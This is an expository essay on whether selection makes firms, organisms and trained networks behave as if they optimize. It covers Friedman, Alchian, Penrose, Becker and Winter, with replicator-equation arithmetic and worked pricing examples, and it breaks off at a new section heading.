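# Selection arguments for as-if optimization in firms, organisms and trained networks

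## What does it mean to say that selection makes something behave as if it optimizes?

Economists often describe firms as maximizing profit. Biologists describe animals as maximizing their reproductive success, and some AI researchers describe a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights) as maximizing the reward it received in training. People who write this way usually have an argument from selection in mind. Some process kept the firms, animals or networks that scored well and dropped the ones that scored badly, so the survivors should look as though somebody had optimized them, whatever went on inside them. Few of these writers think that a shopkeeper solves equations or that a beetle thinks about how many descendants it will have.

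How much this argument proves depends on what "look as though" means, and on what the sorting process can and cannot do.

### As-if claims and procedural claims

The economist Milton Friedman gave the two best-known illustrations in a 1953 essay on method. One supposes that each leaf on a tree sits where it would if it were trying to catch as much sunlight as its neighbours allow, knew the physics of light, and could move at once to any free spot. This predicts denser leaves on the south side than on the north, and less of a difference, or none, when the tree grows on a northern slope or something shades its south side. Leaves know no physics and do not move from place to place, but the predictions are roughly right because leaves grow only where there is light.

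Friedman's other case is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by assuming that he knows the formulas for the best angles, measures the table by eye and calculates instantly. He does none of this, and if asked may say that he just figures it out. The prediction still works because someone who could not reach about the same result by some method would not be an expert.

Both are claims of as-if maximization, meaning that the behaviour matches what a maximizer of some quantity would do, however that behaviour comes about. The stronger, procedural claim is that the system represents the quantity and chooses by comparing its options against it. This is plainly false for leaves. It is less clear-cut for the billiard player, who really is trying to pot the ball but doesn't use the formulas to do it. Herbert Simon, who drew a similar line in *From Substantive to Procedural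 Rationality*, saw that the weaker claim attracted economists because they had no reason to learn any psychology as long as they could assume maximization.

Biologists make a similar distinction between ultimate explanations of why an organism has one trait rather than another and proximate explanations of how the trait physically comes about. Wilson (2012), in *A tale of two classics*, gives the example of desert animals, many of which are sandy in colour. Anyone who knows that predators hunt by sight can predict this for snails, reptiles and birds without knowing about their pigments, which differ. Wilson also points out that Friedman's three examples rest on different kinds of selection: genetic evolution for the tree, long practice for the player, and cultural selection for the firm, which survives because competitors that made less money failed.

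Selection arguments about firms, organisms and trained networks share three conditions. First, variants differ. Second, the differences persist because something carries successful variants forward, such as genes in an organism, habits in a firm or weights in a network. Third, some quantity, called the selection criterion, determines which variants spread. The argument is that the survivors will look optimized when these conditions hold.

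The selection criterion is easy to confuse with the maximand, the quantity an observer describes the survivors as maximizing, but the two can differ. An observer can also pick the wrong maximand. In Wilson's example, a foraging animal seems to maximize its energy intake per minute but is balancing food against the risk of being eaten.

### The arithmetic of selection

The simplest model of selection tracks shares of a population. Let $x_i$ be the share of type $i$ and $f_i$ its fitness, which here means just the factor by which the type multiplies in one round. The average over the population is $\bar f = \sum_i x_i f_i$. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, writes the share in the next round as

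$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}.$$

Types that multiply faster than average gain population share from those that multiply more slowly. Suppose three types start at 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the population and multiply by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 per round, respectively.

| Round | Share of type 1.0 | Share of type 1.1 | Share of type 1.2 | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.011 |
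| 25 | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% | 1.102 |
| 50 | 0.9% | 10.3% | 88.8% | 1.188 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.200 |

The population's average rose because the mixture of types changed, not because any individual improved. The middle type's members multiply at the same rate throughout, but their share grows only until round 25. It then shrinks because the average rate has overtaken theirs.

If each round changes the shares only slightly, one can treat time as continuous. The change in one round is $x_i' - x_i = x_i (f_i - \bar f)/\bar f$. Harper drops the $\bar f$ underneath, which is always positive and so affects only the speed, and gets the replicator equation:

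$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

In this equation $f_i$ is a growth rate, whereas in the table it was a multiplication factor. The growth rate is the logarithm of that factor, so a type that multiplies by 1.0 stays the same size and has a growth rate of 0, as *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) notes. The growth rates for the three types above are about 0, 0.095 and 0.182. With these rates, the replicator equation reproduces the table.

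How fast does the average rise? If each type's fitness stays constant, Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, gets the answer in one line, by differentiating $\bar f$ and substituting the replicator equation:

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i (f_i - \bar f)\,x_i = \mathrm{Var}(f) \ge 0.$$

The average rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness in the population, which is a simple version of what biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. (The Price equation, discussed later, is a more general result of the same kind.) Selection therefore raises the average only while fitness differs within the population. In the example, the average rises about five times as fast around round 25, when the three types hold nearly equal shares, as in the first round, and it stops rising once one type makes up the whole population.

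If a fourth type, worth 1.3, is absent from the population at the start, its share stays at zero for ever, because the equation multiplies each type's current share. Had it made up one millionth of the population at the start, it would have held about 94 per cent by round 150. Selection picks only among variants that somebody or something has tried, and the equation has no term for producing new ones.

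### Four claims

When people say that selection produces optimizers, they may mean any of the following.

1. The population's average of the selection criterion rises.
2. The process ends at the best available variant.
3. An observer can describe each survivor as maximizing some quantity.
4. Each survivor aims at that quantity.

The list runs from a weak claim about a population to a strong claim about what happens inside its members. None of the first three claims implies the next, though it is tempting to show one and then assume the next.

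Selection does not even guarantee that average fitness rises. Krug's result needs constant fitnesses, but a type's fitness often depends on which other types are present. The replicator equation allows for this. In the version in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), each type's fitness is the sum of all the types' effects on it, weighted by their shares of the population. Suppose individuals meet at random in pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are growth rates. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defectors do better than cooperators in any mixture, so their share grows and the average falls from near 3 towards 1, even though each defector is doing the best it can against whomever it meets. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent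 analogy*, uses the same game to distinguish the claim that natural selection maximizes something from the claim that individuals do.

Even if selection raises the average, the process can stop short of the best variant. Imagine four variants in a row, worth 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3, with offspring that differ from their parent by at most one place. A population that starts at 1.0 climbs to 1.2, and its average rises all the way. After that, the offspring that land on 1.1 keep dying out, and the population reaches 1.3 only if one of their few descendants happens to land there. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) describes the same difficulty for systems with thousands of adjustable parameters, such as proteins or networks of neurons. If performance is a smooth landscape over those parameters, small steps easily find the top, but if the landscape is rough, with a great many local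 peaks, they will practically never find the highest one. Bialek thinks nobody really knows which picture fits real organisms.

Chance can also keep a fitter type from spreading. The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, but a new variant starts as one individual. In a simple model of random births and deaths, Krug shows that a single newcomer with a relative advantage $s$ takes over a large population with probability $s/(1+s)$. A single 1.3 type in a population of 1.2s would have an advantage of about 8 per cent, so it would die out 12 times out of 13.

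There is also the question of what "best available" means, and a claim of optimality says little until someone answers it. Bialek asks anyone who makes such a claim to define the quantity, to explain why it cannot be arbitrarily large, and to derive something that could turn out false. His classic example is the compound eye of an insect, an array of tiny lenses on a roughly spherical head. With lenses of width $d$ on a head of radius $R$, each lens covers an angle of about $d/R$, so smaller lenses give a finer image. But light of wavelength $\lambda$ spreads as it passes through a small opening, and blurs the image by an angle of about $\lambda/d$, which favours larger lenses. The two effects balance at

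$$d \approx \sqrt{\lambda R},$$

which comes to about 22 micrometres for green light and a head one millimetre in radius. An insect with a head four times as large should have lenses twice as wide. Horace Barlow went through the drawers of a Cambridge museum, measured insects of many sizes, and found that lens size does follow the square root of head size. The claim has limits, and they are part of what makes it a good one. In dim light an eye does better with larger lenses that catch more photons, so sharpness is the right maximand for a big, slow insect that flies at noon and the wrong one for many others.

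Suppose that the best available variant has won. Saying that it maximizes something has content only if the quantity stays the same from one situation to the next. Otherwise the claim is true of any behavior, since an observer can always invent a quantity that is high for whatever the variant does and low for everything else. Economists make this idea precise. If an individual can rank all its options consistently, then, under certain conditions, each option can be given a number such that the individual always takes the one with the highest number. Economists call this assignment a utility function, and, as *Evolutionarily stable preferences* stresses, they treat it as a mathematical tool and do not take the maximizing literally.

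Selection does not have to produce that kind of consistency. Suppose the only variants ever tried are a few crude rules for choosing between foods, and the most successful rule takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Selection favors that rule because no better one was tried. Yet no set of numbers can describe its choices, since A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

Even a very good forager can make inconsistent choices, so poor materials are not always the explanation. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can choose food A over B, B over C, and C over A. It can also change its choice between two foods when a third, apparently irrelevant one appears. This happens because the foods available now help predict which foods will be available soon. An option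 may be about to disappear, or a better one about to return. The animal is maximizing its intake over time, but an observer who looked for a fixed ranking of the foods would conclude that it was irrational.

Something can fit an optimizing description without having the matching aim. The leaves fit one and have no aim at all. A creature can also have an aim that differs from the quantity it appears to maximize. For example, an animal might seek out sweet tastes in a forest where the sweetest fruit always has the most calories. It would behave like a calorie maximizer, and watching what it eats in that forest would not reveal whether it seeks sweetness or calories. Offering it saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, would reveal this.

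## What did Alchian and Friedman claim about firms?

In the 1930s and 1940s several economists asked managers how they set prices, and the answers did not fit the textbook. The textbook firm compares its marginal revenue (what one more unit would bring in) with its marginal cost (what one more unit would cost to make) and expands until the two are equal, since any unit after that would cost more than it earned. The managers said they worked out the average cost of a unit, including overheads, and added a customary markup.

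HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* traces the dispute to a 1939 study by Robert Hall and Charles Hitch at Oxford and a 1946 paper by Richard Lester. The surveys found no clear sign that firms cut employment when wages rose, as the theory predicts. Fritz Machlup defended the theory by comparing a manager to a driver overtaking another car. The driver judges the whole situation at once, although a theory of overtaking would have to list the speeds and distances separately. Roy Harrod, who published alongside Hall and Hitch, had already suggested a different answer, that a business procedure might start by accident and stay in use because it gave better results. He thought economists should therefore respect a widespread practice even when they cannot see the reason for it.

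Lester argued that the theory was wrong because businessmen don't think in marginal terms, and Machlup defended it by arguing that they do. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) quotes Armen Alchian, an economist in Los Angeles, calling both positions irrelevant. Alchian made the point in a classroom and considered it too obvious to publish, until his colleague Stephen Enke persuaded him to write it up.

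### Alchian's argument

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) begins with a point he took from Gerhard Tintner, that a manager cannot act on the instruction "maximize profit" when the future is uncertain. Suppose one plan is equally likely to earn 0 or 300, and another is equally likely to earn 100 or 140. The first has the higher average, 150 against 120, but the second earns more if things go badly. Nobody can say beforehand which plan will do better. In Alchian's view, choosing the higher average ignores the spread of outcomes, which causes the difficulty. The instruction has a clear meaning only when the worst result of one plan beats the best result of the other.

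Afterwards, though, it is clear which firms made money. Those that made a profit survive and those that lost money disappear, whether reasoning or luck got them there. Alchian insists that survival does not require maximum profit. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs.

He first assumes away all foresight, to show how much this test can do by itself. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day. If the petrol moves to a different road, the traffic moves too, even though no traveller has changed route, because those stranded on that road can start again. The travellers still moving are lucky, though an onlooker might call them far-sighted. The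 prediction requires only enough travellers to cover all the roads.

Might a long run of success at least show skill? Alchian answers with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. The chance that a pair is still playing after $n$ tosses is about

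$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

which leaves about 78 of the million pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand. (Alchian's own figures are a little higher, at a hundred-odd and a dozen.) The formula also implies that a pair which has lasted ten years has about a 5 per cent chance of stopping in the next year, while for one that has lasted a century the chance is half a per cent. Older pairs look sturdier, and there is no skill anywhere in the game. A firm's hundredth birthday therefore tells an economist nothing about its management until he knows how many firms started out and how large and frequent their gambles were.

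Alchian then reintroduces purposeful behavior. Managers want profits, but they can't calculate the best action, so they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He uses this to explain the survey answers, treating the conventional markup as a copied habit that was once associated with success. Some firms innovate deliberately, while others copy imperfectly and happen on something that works. In his analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection.

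Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best policy. It works only if the firm can tell whether each trial was an improvement, and only if it can reach the best policy without doing worse along the way. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to climb down first or jump. When conditions keep changing, the firm learns only whether a policy was tolerable. It can't tell whether this year's policy was better than last year's, because the changing conditions also affect the results.

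### What an economist can still predict

Suppose that wages rise and every businessman, when asked, says that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Lester would have counted this against the theory. Alchian points out that firms which already use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, and so a better chance of surviving and growing. For example, suppose one kind of firm uses 10 workers and 4 machines, and another uses 6 workers and 8 machines to make the same output. If a worker and a machine each cost 10, both firms spend 140. If the wage rises to 12, the first spends 160 and the second 152. As in the replicator example, the mixture then changes: the second kind becomes a larger share of the industry, so the average number of workers per machine falls even though no manager has adjusted anything.

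The economist in this example needs marginal analysis to work out which firms the new wage favours, but the managers don't, and their answers to a questionnaire can't refute it. The analysis predicts only the direction of change in the population of firms, not the size of the change or what any particular firm will do. The prediction also holds only if firms of the favoured kind already exist. Alchian warns that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on the action they would have chosen with perfect foresight.

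### How Friedman used it

In a 1951 paper on profit maximization, Enke argued that if firms compete actively, only those that come close to the best policy, by luck or skill, will earn enough to survive in the long run. Economists can then make predictions about the industry as if every firm knew how to maximize profits. He did not extend this argument to the short run or to sheltered monopolies.

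If three kinds of firm can make a unit for 10, 9 and 8, they all make money and survive at a price of 11. If the cheapest producers expand and others copy them, the extra output pushes the price down towards 8, and the firms with costs of 10 and 9 start to lose money. At that point only the firms with the lowest cost can break even, so the weak test and the strong test pick out the same firms, though these are only the best of the kinds that somebody has tried.

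With little competition, surviving firms can be far from the best. Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, models a market of two firms that choose their inputs and products at random. A new firm, which also chooses at random, replaces any firm that loses money, while a firm that at least breaks even repeats its choices. In the long run, both firms earn the maximum profit in only 16 per cent of cases. They earn some profit in another 52 per cent and just break even in the remaining 32 per cent. Mediocre firms can survive because no third firm can enter and undercut them. The model therefore illustrates Alchian's test without Enke's condition, but it is not evidence about an industry with hundreds of rivals.

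Friedman used the argument to defend assuming maximization. In his 1953 essay, which is also the source of the leaves and billiard player examples, he argued that firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and were maximizing their expected returns. He thought a businessman's statement that he prices at average cost was about as informative as a billiard player's statement that he just figures out his shots. He compared surveys of how businessmen set prices to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians how they had lived so long.

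Friedman's essay makes the selection argument in one paragraph, which Manne and Zywicki (2014) reproduce in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*. He argues that whatever determines a business's behaviour, even habit or chance, the business prospers and gets the resources to expand when that behaviour happens to fit informed maximization. When it doesn't, the business tends to lose resources and can last only if outsiders keep adding more. Friedman concludes that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption of maximization.

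On Alchian's account, Friedman's sentence about losing resources is wrong, or at least incomplete. A firm that earns 8 per cent when it could have earned 10 is not maximizing, but it isn't losing resources either. It may lose market share to a rival that earns 10 and reinvests the difference, and if that goes on long enough and pushes prices down, the first firm's profits may vanish. This is Enke's process, which Friedman's paragraph takes for granted. Alchian had considered treating positive and maximum profit as equivalent under perfect competition, but he rejected the idea because, he wrote, it hid an important difference behind a very implausible assumption.

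Friedman concedes Tintner's point in a footnote, agreeing that a firm cannot deliberately maximize profits under uncertainty. He therefore writes of expected returns, which he defines broadly. A firm might rank its plans by their average money receipts, which he thinks is perhaps the better fit for firms, or by expected utility, which can count a heavy loss for more than an equal gain. He leaves the choice open as a side issue. But the two rankings can put different plans first, and his selection argument doesn't establish which one makes a firm more likely to survive. In the earlier example, a firm that would go bankrupt after one year of zero earnings has good reason to avoid the plan with the higher average.

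Friedman's case rested only partly on selection. He gave more weight to the many applications in which economists had assumed maximization without being contradicted, though he admitted that this evidence was scattered and hard to document. He also held that a hypothesis must come with an account of where it works. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. He never said in which industries the assumption of maximization works badly.

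Economists nevertheless came to speak of an "Alchian thesis", that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, argues that Alchian clearly rejected this thesis and that readers had accepted Friedman's account of him without question. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) also reads Alchian as making the milder claim, about relative superiority. Levallois thinks Kay overstates Alchian's distance from the thesis, because Levallois reads Alchian as trusting that an industry would come to consist of maximizing firms.

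The 1950 text mostly supports Kay, but it also gives Levallois some support. Alchian writes that survival conditions "may push" the surviving firms towards an optimum that none of them can know. In his last substantive footnote, he even allows readers to take the paper as an explanation of why models of perfectly informed firms predict well, and then reminds them of the dangers. He had in effect anticipated Friedman's version. But he never says that firms reach the optimum, and the assumption that each firm maximizes requires them to be at or near it.

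The stronger reading is still in use. Manne and Zywicki argue that selection lets economists model firms as rational even if the people in them are not, and that a firm's survival is some evidence that its odd-looking practices are efficient. They mean efficient compared with firms that failed, which is close to Alchian's claim. But Borel's coin-tossers show why this inference needs care, since the pairs still playing after a century lasted by chance rather than through better practices.

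### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, who later became known for a theory of how firms grow, attacked Alchian's argument in 1952. She complained that biological analogies explain events without the "conscious willed decisions of human beings", as Liberty Matters (2017) quotes her. Managers seek profit on purpose, and she thought a theory that treated their innovations as chance mutations could not explain them. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she also worried that such language made the growth of large firms seem natural and even inevitable, and drew attention away from public policy. Firms also have no genes, and Alchian had not made clear what keeps a firm's behaviour the same from one year to the next.

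Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had added because readers of an early draft thought it would help. Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's opening page, where he says that the approach embodies the principles of biological evolution.

Alchian was right that the argument doesn't depend on biology, since his examples of the travellers and the coin-tossers involve none. It does require persistence, though. The travellers stay on the road they started on. If they changed roads at random every mile, the availability of petrol would still determine who was moving now, but an economist couldn't use it to predict who would be moving tomorrow. Imitation provides some persistence, but a firm can drop a copied practice as easily as it adopted it. Sidney Winter later built much of his critique around the question of what persists.

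Garcia Gojon recounts two further exchanges between Penrose and Alchian. Penrose asked how economists could know which firms would survive without also knowing how to make a profit. Alchian answered that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a given case. This seems right, since one can know that bakeries with fewer bakers will do better without knowing how to run one. Penrose's second objection was stronger. The argument needs intense competition to produce textbook-like results, and she saw no reason to expect intense competition among firms that act at random. Alchian replied that the market selects on realized profits, whatever anyone intended. That explains which firms survive at a given price, but in the example with costs of 10, 9 and 8, the price fell because firms expanded and copied the cheapest method. People who want profit do this,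 and firms that reinvested their earnings purely out of habit might too, but then the theory has to assume the habit.

### Becker's random shoppers

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that one familiar result needs neither rational individuals nor selection. The law of demand says that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Economists usually derive it from shoppers who maximize their satisfaction. Becker imagined shoppers who spend their whole income $M$ on two goods but choose at random, with every affordable split equally likely. If bread costs $p$ a loaf, a shopper can buy anything from no loaves to $M/p$, so a large crowd buys on average

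$$\bar x = \frac{M}{2p}$$

loaves each. With an income of 100 and both goods priced at 1, that is 50 loaves. If bread goes up to 2, the average drops to 25.

Some of this drop happens because dearer bread makes the shoppers poorer. To remove that effect, Becker gave them enough extra income to afford the old average basket of 50 loaves and 50 units of the other good, which now costs 150. At the new price $p'$ the average becomes

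$$\bar x' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M}{2p}+\frac{M}{2p'}\right),$$

or 37.5 loaves. This is below 50, and the formula gives a lower number than before whenever $p'$ is greater than $p$. Any single shopper may well buy more bread after the price rise. The average falls because the higher price has removed the bread-heavy baskets from what people can afford and the extra income has added baskets with more of the other good.

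Someone who saw only the averages could describe them as the choices of a single shopper who maximizes the product of the two quantities, since that shopper would also spend half of any income on each good. Nobody in the crowd is maximizing that product. The result depends on how the random choices are distributed, and a crowd that shifted towards bread whenever bread became more expensive could violate the law of demand.

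Becker made a similar argument about firms: losses use up the resources of those with the wrong routines, so they shrink and then close. According to the HET Website history, Israel Kirzner objected that this treats prices as given. One shopper among many can take the price of bread as fixed, but the prices that determine whether a firm makes a loss depend on what all the firms do. If most firms behave irrationally, prices will reflect that, and firms with the wrong routines may stay profitable.

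## Why did Winter reject the argument?

Sidney Winter, then a graduate student at Yale, wrote his dissertation on Friedman's paragraph about natural selection. It appeared as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Winter accepted that markets select, but asked what a market has to be like for selection to leave it full of firms that act like maximizers. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls building simple models of an industry under selection and finding that Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned.

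### Behaviour has to last

Friedman had allowed the cause of a firm's behaviour to be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Winter objected to including random chance. Suppose there are two ways to run a bakery. Bakeries that use the better one grow by 20 per cent a year, and the others stay the same size. Every January each bakery tosses a coin to decide which method to use. By December the bakeries using the better method own 55 per cent of the industry's ovens, but in January they all toss again and the better method's share returns to 50 per cent, so the gains from selection don't accumulate.

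Now suppose that only a fraction $r$ of the industry tosses again each January, while the rest carry on as before. If $x$ is the better method's share of the ovens, next year's share is

$$x' = (1-r)\,\frac{1.2x}{1+0.2x} + \frac{r}{2}.$$

The first term is the replicator rule from earlier, and the second is the effect of the coins. The share settles at 77 per cent when one bakery in ten tosses again, and at 97 per cent when one in a hundred does.

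Friedman could say he meant only that chance gives a firm its habit once, and that the firm keeps it as long as the habit is profitable. That is a natural way to read him, and it fixes this step of the argument. But the argument then depends on firms' habits lasting, which his essay doesn't show. Winter's later work with Richard Nelson on routines was partly an attempt to show that they do.

New firms cause the same problem. If no established bakery ever changes its method, but newcomers take over a tenth of the ovens each year and half of them choose the worse method, the equation is unchanged and the better method's share again stops at 77 per cent. Friedman has a fairly good answer here, that newcomers look at what existing firms do before they start. If nine in ten copy the better method, its share settles at 96 per cent. He could add that failing newcomers tend to be small, so an economist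 predicting an industry's output can ignore them. Whether either reply is true varies by industry.

### The best firm has to exist, and to grow

Selection also cannot favour a maximizing firm unless one already exists. A firm that faces ten yes-or-no decisions can combine them in 1,024 ways. If 500 firms choose at random, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them chooses the best combination. With twenty decisions, the chance falls to about one in 2,000.

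Friedman could reply, as Alchian had already argued, that firms imitate and experiment in pursuit of profit rather than choosing at random. If each decision affects profit separately, a firm can get all twenty right by trying them one at a time. This works less well when the decisions depend on each other. For example, a night shift might be profitable only with a delivery van, and the van only with a second shop. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Levinthal in which firms become much worse at finding improvements as their policies become more interdependent.

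Even if a maximizing firm exists, it still has to expand, and its owner may not want it to. Suppose one bakery earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, but its owner spends most of the profit and the bakery grows by only 4 per cent. Another earns 8 per cent and reinvests it all. If they start with equal capital, the less profitable bakery has 68 per cent of the combined total after twenty years. Blume and Easley (2002) model this formally in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, where a firm's survival depends on its owner's patience as well as its rate of return.

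Friedman answers this objection by appealing to the capital market. If the first bakery makes better use of money, outsiders should be eager to lend to it or buy it, whatever its owner does with the profits. Blume and Easley treat this as a separate version of the argument. It needs its own defence because it works only if investors can recognize the better firm.

It is also unclear which of the two bakeries is the maximizer, since the first earns a higher return on its capital and the second grows faster. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, revisited and extended Winter's critique, arguing that the meaning of maximizing behaviour is not straightforward in an evolutionary setting.

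Growth can also change which behaviour is best. Say a bakery can make 100 loaves by day at a cost of 6 each and another 100 by night at 10 each. At a price of 12, bakeries that always run both shifts earn 800, and those that run only the day shift earn 600. The two-shift bakeries therefore expand, and the extra bread pushes the price down to 9. Now they earn 200 and the day-only bakeries earn 300. Blume and Easley quote a later warning from Nelson and Winter that the ranking of rules by profit may change with market conditions. A defender of Friedman can point out that a bakery which runs the night shift only when the price is above 10 does at least as well as both of the others at every price. But it gains on the two-shift bakeries only when the price falls below 10, because above 10 it runs both shifts too.

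Finally, selection may be too weak to matter much. Maximizers that grow 10 per cent a year faster than everyone else need 46 years to go from a tenth of an industry to nine tenths, and about 440 years if they grow only 1 per cent faster. *Evolutionary Logics* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition takes a very long time to settle, and in which a weaker strategy that is well established early often persists.

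A defender of Friedman could reply that selection is slow when little is at stake. A firm that grows almost as fast as a maximizer must be earning almost as much, so an economist who calls it a maximizer isn't far wrong. This defense doesn't apply to a sheltered monopoly, which can forgo a third of its possible profit for decades because it has no competitors to take its customers. The defense also assumes that firms with nearly equal profits behave in nearly the same way, which may not be true.

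### Responses that no market has tested

Economists assume maximization mainly to predict what firms will do when something changes, such as a tax, a wage or the price of oil. Winter's most damaging objection concerns this use. Two firms with different rules can act alike in every situation that has come up so far. Their profits have been the same, so selection has not favored either rule. The firms may still act differently when a new situation arises.

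Take a firm that is the only seller of its product in a town. If it charges $p$ it sells $a-p$ units, where $a$ is the price at which nobody buys, and each unit costs it $c$. Its profit is

$$\pi(p) = (p-c)(a-p).$$

This is highest where the derivative, $a + c - 2p$, is zero, so a maximizer charges

$$p^* = \frac{a+c}{2}.$$

With $a = 120$ and $c = 40$, the profit-maximizing price is 80. In other, identical towns, firms follow a cruder rule and charge double their cost, as many managers in the pricing surveys might have done. That price is also 80. Both kinds of firm sell 40 units and earn 1,600, so if they reinvest their profits, they grow at the same rate.

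| Situation | Maximizer's price | Markup firm's price | Maximizer's profit | Markup firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Costs and customers' budgets double | 160 | 160 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Tax of 2 per unit | 81 | 84 | 1,521 | 1,512 |
| Tax of 10 per unit | 85 | 100 | 1,225 | 1,000 |
| Demand falls ($a = 100$) | 70 | 80 | 900 | 800 |

An economist who assumes maximization predicts that a tax of 10 will raise the price by 5 and bring in 350 per town. In the towns with markup firms, the price rises by 20 and the tax brings in 200. When demand falls, the markup firms don't change their price at all. The economist could not have foreseen these responses even with decades of data in which every firm charged exactly what a maximizer would have charged.

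Once the tax arrives, markup firms earn less than maximizers and gradually lose towns to them, so selection should eventually make the prediction come true. How long this takes depends on how much capital a firm needs. Suppose it needs 16,000 per town, which makes today's return 10 per cent. After the tax, maximizers earn 7.7 per cent and markup firms 6.3. If both reinvest everything and each kind begins with half the towns, the maximizers need about 167 years to reach nine tenths of the towns. Prices could adjust much sooner if markup firms copied the maximizers, but the prediction would still be wrong about the tax's effect next year.

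A better reply is that real firms have lived through many taxes, slumps and shortages. A rule that has survived them all must fit a wide range of conditions, so we can expect it to fit the next one too. Friedman's billiard player is convincing for roughly this reason, since he has played thousands of different shots and we trust him with a layout he has never seen. The same reasoning would apply to a firm with a varied enough past.

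But the variety must include situations in which the two pricing rules differ. The rules agree whenever $a = 3c$, and general inflation preserves that ratio because it raises costs and budgets by the same proportion. A firm could change its price every month through a century of inflation and never meet such a situation.

Even when a firm's price differs from the profit-maximizing price, the penalty can be tiny. In this example, a firm that charges $p$ instead of the profit-maximizing price $p^*$ loses $(p-p^*)^2$ in profit. With a tax of 2, the markup firm raises its price by four times as much as the economist predicts, but gives up only 0.6 per cent of its possible profit. This is also a problem for the claim that weak selection goes with small mistakes, because the mistake is small in profit but the economist was trying to predict the price.

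A sensible manager might stop doubling costs as customers left, but the manager's good sense would then explain the response. Friedman appealed to selection so that economists would not have to rely on managers' good sense.

Alchian's milder prediction is that a change favours whichever existing firms happen to suit it. This is better supported, because the maximizers do gain on the markup firms after the tax.

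### Why not assume selection instead?

The economist Tjalling Koopmans had raised a more general difficulty in 1957, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote. He argued that if people believe in profit maximization because markets penalize firms that depart from it, their theory should start from the penalty and derive maximization, which would follow only in some circumstances.

The two starting points give different predictions for the taxed towns. A theory that assumes maximization predicts a price of 85 immediately. A theory that assumes selection starts from the rules firms follow. If half the firms charge double their costs and the rest maximize, the average price is 92.5 in the first year and then falls gradually towards 85 as the maximizers expand. The second theory includes the first as a special case and also predicts how long it takes for that case to apply.

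Winter's theory is harder to use, though, because an economist has to find out which rules firms follow, how many firms follow each and how fast those firms grow. Calculating the profit-maximizing price takes one line of algebra. Friedman could fairly say that he was offering a shortcut, like ignoring air resistance when calculating how long a ball takes to fall from a roof.

Winter answers this in the 2016 essay, using Friedman's own example of falling bodies. He agrees that a formula can be a good engineering approximation in a particular setting, but says it may still be a very poor theory in general. In his view, a good theory of the firm would show when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. Physics does this for the vacuum formula, since a theory of air resistance explains why the formula works for the ball and fails for the feather. If maximization works because of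 selection, economists should be able to use the theory of selection to work out when the assumption is reasonable, and they can't do that if they only mention selection to justify the assumption.

### When the argument holds

Winter did find cases in which selection produces maximizers. In *Competition and Selection* (2008), he describes the claim that a firm must maximize profit to survive as an informal statement of what a class of theorems shows, and adds that those theorems need strong assumptions. The objections above suggest what those assumptions must cover. Firms must keep their rules while those rules are profitable, and at least one firm must already act as a maximizer would under prevailing conditions. Profitable firms must expand without losing their advantage, and loss-making firms must shrink. Competition must be strong enough that mediocre firms can't survive easily, newcomers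 must not keep reintroducing worse rules, and conditions must remain stable long enough for selection to finish.

When all of that is true, an economist can assume maximization in comparing an industry before a permanent tax and long after its introduction, provided that some firm responds to the tax as a maximizer would. This is close to Enke's long-run version of the argument.

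## How do Nelson and Winter explain firms without optimization?

In his critique, Winter explained when economists should not treat firms as maximizers, but not what they should assume instead. He developed an alternative with Richard Nelson, an economist of technology and growth and a former colleague at the RAND Corporation. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) describe firms that seek profit but never calculate how to maximize it. These firms keep doing what they know how to do, and look for something better when profits are disappointing. The more profitable firms tend to drive out the rest.

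### Routines, search and satisficing

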